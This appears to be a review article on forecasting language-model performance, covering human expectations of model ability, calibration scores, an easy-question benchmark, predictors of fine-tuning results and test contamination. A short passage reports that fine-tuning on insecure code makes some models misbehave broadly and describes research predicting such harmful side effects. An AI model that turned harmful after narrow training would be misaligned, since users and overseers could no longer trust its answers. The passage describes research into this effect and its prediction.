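In everyday use, people usually see a model succeed or fail at something and then decide what else to trust it with. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. They took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid surveys. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey did not name any model. It produced 18,972 such judgements, 15 from each person.

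For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom didn't change their expectations of its arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that did change beliefs, and used it to choose more of them. People's generalisations were regular enough for BERT to predict fairly well from the text which pairs would change beliefs (AUROC 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the earlier answer was right). The predicted chance that someone would revise a belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

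Regular generalisations can still be wrong, and a stronger model can then do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models, to which this report adds numbers. Model 1 answers 100 arithmetic questions correctly and nothing else. Model 2 answers the same 100 correctly, plus 100 on multivariable calculus, but misses all 100 on single-variable calculus. A user who sees that model 1 can only do arithmetic gives it only the arithmetic questions, and all its answers are correct. The same user sees model 2 solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 67% right, although it can do everything that model 1 can.

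To test whether real models behave like this, Vafa and colleagues compared people's beliefs *b*, as estimated by BERT, with whether each model was actually right (*y* = 1) or wrong (*y* = 0). They scored each case by

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

and rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ says how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ sure that it will be right. Higher scores are better.

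| Model | Relies on it above 50% | Above 90% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of eight models for users who accept even odds of a correct answer, but the worst for users who need to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

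The 50% column would rise with a model's accuracy even if people had learnt nothing about the model. Someone who gave every answer a 60% chance of being right would score 0.4 plus a fifth of the model's accuracy, and so would score higher on GPT-4 than on Alpaca. In the 99% column, a wrong answer weighs 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is almost exactly the average doubt people felt about the questions the model got wrong. That doubt was below 40% for every model in the table, so people gave the models' mistakes, on average, a better than 60% chance of being right, which is a clear sign of miscalibration. The difference between models is much less clear. GPT-4 and Alpaca are 1.3 points apart in the 99% column, and the estimates come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, although the scores fall fairly steadily with model size.

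Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with 2026 models. Vafa and colleagues thought people's generalisations might change as they learned more about the technology, and recommended collecting new judgements over time.

### The wrong scale of difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge a model as they would judge a person, by how hard the task is for humans, which helps to explain why they generalise badly. This method works for judging people because someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always add, and someone who can't add is unlikely to solve the equation.

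Suppose an observer thinks that an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent solves 80% and 10%. The observer at first gives the agent a 35% chance of solving a hard problem. If it fails one, its chance of solving another falls to 25%. If it instead fails an easy problem, its chance of solving a hard one falls to 12%, because strong agents rarely fail easy problems. If it solves a hard problem, the observer becomes 96% sure that it will solve an easy one. These estimates are sound if the agent finds the same problems easy and hard that people do. If a model's successes don't follow that order, a failure on an easy problem is no more informative than a failure on a hard one, and the 96% confidence is unfounded.

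Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test to ChatGPT 3.5 and to people, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%. ChatGPT's successes had no detectable relation to human difficulty, though a sample of 414 problems could miss a weak one. Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 participants for accuracy in predicting ChatGPT's answers. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by about 3 points. Another group, predicting a randomly chosen person's answers, lowered theirs by 6.5 points. Participants apparently knew that a model isn't quite like a person, but adjusted their predictions only about half as much as they needed to.

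Other laboratory studies have had similar results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) tested predictions about choices rather than skill. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

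According to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), a model's accuracy varies greatly between prediction tasks built on the same dataset, and differences in its subject knowledge don't explain this. This variation makes generalising even harder, since a researcher who finds that a model predicts one survey column well has little assurance that it will predict another well.

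### Easy questions that models still miss

These experiments used older models, and today's are much better at almost everything. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 elementary questions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

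The team at Google wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models from earlier in the year got wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be simple to explain and easy for a person without special knowledge, and failing it had to look absurd for a model known for advanced mathematics. The team then made families of four questions from the chosen ones by changing the wording, objects or layout. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), at least three of four human raters had answered each original question correctly.

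How well the models did depends on which event one counts.

| What counts as success | Five best models |
|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Solving a family when allowed four tries | 100% |
| Answering all four questions of a family correctly four times in a row | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

For the weakest of the 18 models, the last figure was 18.6%. Each of the three rows is a possible answer to "Can the model do this?", so a forecaster who says "99%" may be nearly right about one row and badly wrong about another. This makes confidence hard to judge unless the forecaster specifies the event.

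The errors of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, cluster on particular questions that it tends to miss repeatedly. It was right on 97.8% of single tries. If each try were independent, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only about 70% of the time, since $0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$, but it did so for 92.4% of families. This clustering makes errors easier to predict, because a few trial runs on a question reveal much about how the model will do on it. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates compound when a job has many steps. With independent errors, a model that is right 97% of the time would fail more than half of all jobs with 23 steps or more. If the errors cluster on a few kinds of step, some jobs will nearly always fail and the others will nearly always succeed.

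Kelly and colleagues found that mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. People see without effort, which may be why they expect seeing to be easy for a machine that can prove theorems.

The exam is weaker evidence for human superiority than its publicity suggests. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, which is below the score of the best models. Kelly and colleagues also searched for questions that models had missed, so the exam can't show how often models fail ordinary easy questions. That rate is presumably lower than the 2% to 4% found here. If a question is easy for a person, that is now a fairly good sign that the strongest models will get it right on a single attempt.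 But it is a poor guide to which questions they will miss, and those misses matter most to people who feel certain.

### Guessing about a fine-tuned model

People deciding whether to fine-tune a model often start by judging how hard the examples are. The experiments suggest that difficulty for people may not predict difficulty for the model. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments lowered a model's expected score by 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty. A forecaster who does the same will predict a score 9 points lower on a test that is 30 points harder for people than the forecaster's usual ones. If the model's success doesn't depend on human difficulty, all 9 points are error. Some of the people whose forecasts of the 2025 hacking score were too low had made this mistake.

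The damage to a forecast of a total score may be smaller than the damage to forecasts of single answers. Suppose an expert goes through the test questions and gives each one a probability $p_i$ that the tuned model will get it right. The expected score is the average,

$$\text{forecast score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If an expert predicts that a model will answer 95% of the easy-looking half of the questions correctly and 45% of the hard-looking half, the overall forecast is 70%. If the model then scores 70% on both halves, the overall forecast is exactly right, but the forecast for each half is off by 25 points. This would matter if a company stopped checking the model's answers to easy-looking questions, because 30% of them would be wrong instead of the expected 5%.

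Fine-tuning may also change how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Training on a narrow task teaches a model the task's format and wording, and Zhang and colleagues found that models' rankings on different benchmarks agreed much better after identical fine-tuning. Models' strengths may also become less jagged, but nobody has measured whether how hard a question is for people predicts a model's mistakes better after fine-tuning than before. The chess experiment is a reason for caution, because the layout that made the fine-tuned models worse would hardly have affected a human player.

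A small test is a better starting point for a forecast than an impression of the task's difficulty. Running the untuned model on 100 of the test questions gives its starting score to within about 10 percentage points and shows which kinds of question it gets wrong. An expert can then check whether the training examples address those mistakes.

### Does working with models every day help?

Daily use of models gives people quick feedback, which should improve their calibration. But people who work with models a lot also have more reason to feel confident, and it is unclear from the evidence which effect is stronger.

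Dreyfuss and Raux ran the closest thing to a test of learning. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a person, and saw whether each choice succeeded. Half of the problems were easy for people and half were hard. People solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem and 55% found the best policy. When the experimenters described it as a "black box", 15% gave it every problem and 73% found the best policy.

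The difference in presentation suggests that thinking of the AI as a kind of person made learning harder. Sixty rounds isn't much evidence, though. A participant who split the 30 easy problems evenly would have seen 15 attempts by each side, and the 12-point gap between the sides is smaller than the standard error of such a comparison, about 16 points. Someone who uses a model all day sees far more attempts but, like the participants, mostly sees results for tasks they chose to hand over. A user who believes a model can't do something stops asking it to, and may not notice when a new version can.

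Professional skill doesn't seem to be enough to make people's confidence match their accuracy. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. The practitioners who predicted A/B tests were no more accurate when they felt highly confident.

People who follow AI closely can also be too sure about what has already happened. In the summer of 2026, Ajeya Cotra concluded that AI had clearly overtaken the forecast about a paper in a top mathematics journal, but found the case more ambiguous when she checked, according to the review on Planned Obsolescence.

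None of these studies compares daily users of models with other people on the same questions. Carlini's readers probably know more about AI than the average person, but Carlini doesn't break down the results by experience. Vafa and colleagues treat their participants as one group and list this as a limitation. The 2025 benchmark survey recorded experience but scored people on the accuracy of their forecasts.

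A study could directly compare engineers who fine-tune models every week with researchers who rarely do. Both groups would give 90% intervals for the results of the same fine-tuning runs. If one group's intervals contained the result 90% of the time in the long run and the other's 70%, the study would need about 60 unrelated runs to have a good chance of detecting the difference, however many people took part.

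## Do formulas and language models forecast better than experts?

A company that doubts its engineers' forecasts can instead base a forecast on the untuned model's performance or a short trial run, or it can give a language model a written description of the experiment and ask it to predict the score. Researchers can measure the error of these methods on hundreds of finished runs, which is much harder to do with a panel of experts.

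### Measuring the model before fine-tuning

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gave the *i*-th token the probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. This kind of measurement forecasts well across models of very different sizes. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models in the same way, ranking the base models by how well they predicted recent text put about 89% of pairs in the same order as their scores after fine-tuning.

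Choosing between models of the same size is harder. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 variants of a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, varying the texts, filters and exercises. They fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 pairs, they checked whether an indicator measured before fine-tuning correctly predicted which variant did better afterwards.

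| Indicator | Common sense | Answering from supplied documents | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity at filling gaps in a text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on the same task, with examples in the prompt | 57% | 77% | 47% |
| Score on answering from documents, with five examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier trained on five indicators | 75% | 73% | 75% |

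Choosing the variant with the worse ordinary perplexity would have been right in 62% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A likely reason is that some variants had been trained to fill gaps instead of continuing a text, which made them worse at ordinary prediction but better after fine-tuning. Choosing the worse perplexity probably wouldn't work for models that had all been trained on the same exercise.

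Starting scores also predicted final scores less well than one might expect. A variant's score on common-sense questions before fine-tuning predicted its common-sense score afterwards less well than its score on a different task did. For answering from memory, the starting score on that task predicted the final score slightly worse than a coin toss.

Zeng and colleagues trained the classifier in the last row on pairs drawn from 60% of the variants and tested it on pairs from the rest. It was right about 90% of the time on the fifth of pairs whose results differed most, but close to 50% of the time on the fifth that differed least. A developer would have had to keep its top seven or eight picks to be sure of including the best variant, so it is useful only for narrowing the list of candidates.

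### A few minutes of trial training

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a fine-tuned model's score from a description of the dataset and the first steps of training, which show how a particular model responds to particular data. Fourteen of its 24 inputs describe the dataset, such as its size, the share of near-duplicate examples and how low a probability the model gives the dataset's answers. The other ten come from a 100-step trial run, which took about eight minutes, and include how steadily the error falls and how large the weight changes are.

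Gradient boosting turns these inputs into a forecast. It builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by those before it, and adds up their outputs. The team trained it on finished LoRA runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, from a collection of over 1,300, and tested it on 370 runs held back from training. It predicted the tuned model's accuracy on MMLU, averaged over three seeds.

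The table gives the root-mean-square error in points. It counts large misses more heavily than the mean absolute error does.

| What the forecast uses | Error |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of the trial run's error | 7.43 |
| The untuned model's perplexity on the new data | 6.58 |
| The 14 dataset inputs | 3.50 |
| The 10 trial-run inputs | 3.38 |
| Only how fast the error falls in the trial run | 3.33 |
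| Scores of smaller models | 2.11 |
| All 24 inputs | 1.47 |

With all 24 inputs, 95.1% of forecasts were within 3 points of the result and half were within 1 point, which is accurate enough to help someone decide whether to train. A company that trained only when the forecast was at least 55% would have trained 36% of the candidates, including 94.5% of those that reached 55%.

The forecasts were accurate partly because of which runs were chosen. Judging from the reported figures, the scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the average forecast was around 45%. Many of these runs seem to have been poor, and a clearly bad run is easier to recognise than the better of two good ones. For one poor run, the forecast was 21.2% and the result was 20.2%. The model scored 48.7% after the team lowered the learning rate and removed duplicates and odd examples, but it isn't clear which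 change helped because they made them all together.

The target was also an average over three seeds. If the runs had varied by 4.4 points, as the Greek models did, the average would still have varied by about 2.5 points. The forecasts missed by less than that, so the runs in this test must have been more stable than the Greek ones.

The predictor doesn't transfer to a new base model without retraining. The team built separate versions from 400 runs of Llama-3-8B and 450 runs of a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the errors rose to 5.0 and 3.8 points. Collecting the training data also takes a lot of compute. At the three GPU-hours per run that the team gives as typical, 1,300 runs take about 3,900 GPU-hours. Skipping bad runs under the 55% rule would save about 1.75 GPU-hours per candidate, so a company with no existing runs would need to screen over 2,000 candidates to save as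 much compute as it had used.

A predictor trained on past runs can also look better than it is if its training data included runs closely related to the test runs. Zhao and colleagues measured this with a predictor of training curves, scoring its skill relative to a baseline that repeats the last observed value. The predictor scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same series of experiments and 0.28 when it didn't.

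On fine-tuning runs in the same study, the best language models had a skill of 0.63 to 0.65. The best curve-fitting formula, which used only the numbers and no description of the experiment, had a skill of 0.55, meaning it removed more than half of the error left by repeating the last value. The practical value of the better forecasts is less clear. When Zhao and colleagues used them to choose which fine-tuning runs to continue, the results were no better than continuing the runs that were already ahead.

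No forecaster could reliably warn that a run was going to fail. The language models ranked 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones by risk of failure, using what was visible shortly before the failure, and put a failed run above a healthy one about 73% of the time. Giving the models tools and up to twenty turns at least doubled the cost and raised skill by at most 0.11.

Records of similar experiments helped more. With a database of 1,726 past runs, giving one language model the complete curves of the three most similar runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%. With only 17 runs in the database, the gain was about 10%, too small to distinguish from zero. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that records also helped a language model choose between experiments. They measured selection regret, which is how much worse the chosen experiment is than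 the best one. Records from three other pretraining projects cut the model's regret on a fourth by 78%.

### Using fine-tuning to predict later models

Researchers have also used fine-tuning results to make forecasts. Some abilities stay at chance level as models grow, then begin to improve at a certain size. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict that size by fine-tuning smaller models.

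They write a model's score as a flat line followed by a slope:

$$\text{score} = A\max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as models get better, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, *B* is the score at chance level and *A* is the steepness of the rise. Fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more data shifts the point further. The team fitted this shift as

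$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where *D* is the number of training examples and *k*, $\alpha$ and *C* come from the data. They fine-tuned weak models on datasets of different sizes, fitted the curve, and then set *D* to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The answer is a forecast of when an untuned model will show the ability.

On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true point. A difference of 0.1 nats, the unit of loss, means the typical probability the model gives the next token is about 10% higher or lower. In some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing as those used to fit it.

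All four abilities had already appeared in larger models, so the researchers were predicting known results, and the models they studied had at most 13 billion weights. The formula predicts when an ability will appear, but not how high the score will get. That is still useful to a safety team deciding how much margin to leave, because it needs to know, among other things, when a dangerous ability will first appear.

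### Predicting from a description alone

In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can predict a score from a plan, which is all a company has before it collects data or does a trial run. They collected 2,290 results from 1,519 papers and described each experiment's task, data, prompt and scoring, leaving out dataset names and results. The forecaster had to predict a score from 0 to 100. Most of the results concern large commercial models used without fine-tuning, so the test provides little direct evidence about fine-tuned models.

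OpenAI's GPT-5 had a mean absolute error of 14.6 points on results from 2025. Guessing the test set's average score every time would have given an error of 23.0 points, though no forecaster could have known that average beforehand. No other language model came close to GPT-5, and several did no better than guessing the average. GPT-5 also rated its confidence in each forecast, and its error was as low as 9.9 points on accuracy questions where it was highly confident.

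Forecasts with an error of this size are accurate enough to distinguish a plan that will probably score 45% from one that will score 80%, but the team points out that they can't distinguish a method that scores 73% from one that scores 74%. But one forecast cost only about a cent.

Choosing the better of two methods requires less precision. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same kind of method summaries that their experts had read, and it picked the winner in 51.9% of the test pairs. After they fine-tuned it on 6,000 pairs from older papers and gave it a tool to search earlier research, it reached 77.0%. The same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5, only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the training examples were not enough without a stronger model.

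The scoring may make GPT-4.1 look worse before fine-tuning than it was. Each model saw every pair twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and the team counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Guessing separately each time would therefore score 25% on average rather than 50%. GPT-4.1 may have known something about the methods but answered inconsistently, and part of the gain from fine-tuning may be greater consistency.

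The team also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished research projects. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 78%), so the result could be due to chance.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the idea with a much smaller model, which had 8 billion weights and was fine-tuned on most of a set of 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. It picked the better method in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The two methods in each pair were at least 0.8 standard deviations apart on their leaderboard, which excludes the close contests that were hardest for Zeng's classifier.

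### Predicting the next experiment in a series

Researchers usually forecast from the results of their earlier attempts as well as a description of the next experiment. *TasteVal* tests this kind of forecasting with 1,173 experiments from 120 research runs on four machine-learning tasks. For each experiment, a language model is given the task, a description of the planned experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier ones. It then predicts the score on the validation set, the examples used to check progress.

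The tasks use different scales, so the benchmark divides each error by the typical change between one experiment and the next:

$$\text{scaled error} = \min\left(2,\ \frac{|\hat y - y|}{\text{average change between earlier scores in the run}}\right)$$

If the earlier scores in a run were 60, 64 and 62, the average change between consecutive scores is 3. A forecast of 65 for an experiment that scores 63.5 is off by 1.5, so its scaled error is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. Capping the scaled error at 2 stops a few disastrous experiments from dominating the average.

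Using the last score as the forecast gives an average scaled error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561. Both are below 1 because scores usually change less as a run goes on. To estimate the noise floor, the team repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. They found that even someone who knew the true average result would have an error of 0.211. Language models have an error of about 0.41, halfway between 0.608 and this floor.

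Language models may be closer to the lowest achievable forecasting error than the measured gap suggests. The estimate of that floor includes the randomness of training and scoring, but not the different ways a programmer could implement the same description. If that variation is large, forecasters can't avoid part of the remaining error. Extending the trend, the team expects models to close 90% of the gap by October 2030, but this projection relies on a smooth curve fitted to a few years of models and on only four tasks.

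### Can a model predict its own training?

The model itself might be the best source of forecasts about the side effects of fine-tuning. However, putting some of the training examples in the prompt and seeing how the model answers an unrelated question is a poor way to get them. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes some models misbehave in general, but showing them the same code in a prompt doesn't.

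One research group tried to teach a language model to predict the effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned copies of the model on different subjects, such as bad career advice, and recorded how each copy answered questions on other subjects, such as investing. They then trained the original model to give each copy's answers after seeing only a few of that copy's training examples. If this works, a developer can predict how a dataset will change a model without fine-tuning the model on it.

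The group kept half of its 100 subjects out of this training. With a model of 4 billion weights, the method was better than showing the untrained model the same examples at predicting how harmful a copy's answers would be. With half a billion weights, it did worse than a forecast that used the subject of the question and ignored the training data. The training subject had almost no effect on the smaller model's answers, so there was little to predict.

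The group warns that it hasn't tested the method on effects that are hard to foresee. Someone who has seen a few examples of bad advice making a model worse in general can guess the next one. The group tried to produce stranger effects, such as a model adopting a historical figure's views after training on harmless facts, but couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion weights. Transluce's collection of datasets with surprising side effects would allow a harder test, since a much smaller model reproduces those effects.

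### Have the models already read the answers?

A language model may do well on a forecasting test because the result was in its training data. Suppose that it can recall a share $\lambda$ of the results exactly and misses the others by *e* points on average. Its measured error is then

$$(1-\lambda)\,e$$

A modest amount of leakage could make an ordinary forecaster look impressive. If a forecaster with a true error of 19.6 points remembered about a quarter of the results, its error would appear to be 14.6 points.

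Park and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 had memorized published results. Its error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, which could have been in its training data, and 14.6 on results from 2025, after that data ended. Memorization should have made the error on the older results clearly smaller. The team also made forecasts for 79 results from papers that had only just appeared. The error was 15.0 points without a search tool and 14.0 with one.

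Searching is the more serious risk. When the team let GPT-5 search the web for older results, it found about 70% of the papers that contained the answers. They replaced the web search with a tool that excluded those papers, and the error fell only slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0. If a model has open web access and is tested on published results, a large part of its accuracy therefore probably comes from copying.

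In every test pair used by Wen and colleagues, at least one of the two methods appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. In the main test by Mule and colleagues, no method appears in both the training and test sets, but the split mixes years, so the language model could have seen the test methods during pretraining. They therefore added a second test with papers from 2024 or later.

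These protections are temporary. The 2025 results were safe for testing GPT-5, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on them, so a newer model could do better on the same test because it memorized the results. *TasteVal* avoids this problem by keeping its tasks secret, and a company can avoid it by testing the forecaster on its own unpublished runs.

### Experts and models on the same questions

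In three studies, experts and a language model answered the same questions.

| Question | Experts | Language model | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side effect did this dataset cause? (64 datasets) | 63% right | 86% right | 50% (guessing) |
| Which of two methods scored higher? (45 pairs) | 49% right | 64% right | 50% (guessing) |
| What accuracy did the model reach? (140 results) | 19.6 points off | 13.6 points off | 21.7 points off (average score) |

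The first row comes from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* and is the only one about fine-tuning. Any behaviour that the dataset caused counts as a right answer in that row.

In the second comparison, the language model that Wen and colleagues trained was right on 29 of 45 pairs, and the experts' majority vote was right on 22. The difference is small, and the 95% intervals overlap. The model's 77% on the full test set isn't comparable to the experts' 49%, because the 45 pairs were harder.

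The third row is the best evidence in this group about numerical forecasts. Park and colleagues asked six graduate students and a professor, all working on language processing and machine learning, to predict 20 accuracies each. They did only about 10% better than the average score, while GPT-5 did 37% better. But each person had different questions, so there was no group median, which might have come closer to GPT-5. The study is also too small to support broad conclusions about experts in general.

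For most of the methods in this section, no such comparison exists:

- Zeng and colleagues, and the team behind TuneAhead, didn't ask experts to predict the results of their fine-tuning runs.
- Zhao and colleagues didn't test people who watch training curves for a living.
- Snell and colleagues didn't ask anyone else when the abilities would appear.
- *TasteVal* reports no forecasts from the 24 experts who designed experiments for it.
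- The group that trained a model to predict its own behaviour calls it an open question whether the method can foresee what people can't.

TuneAhead's error of 1.5 points can't be compared directly with the 19.6 points of Park's researchers, because the formula used much more information. It drew on a trial run of the model in question and hundreds of earlier results from the same setup, while the researchers had a paragraph about an experiment they had never seen. An engineer with the same trial run and records might also be off by only a few points.
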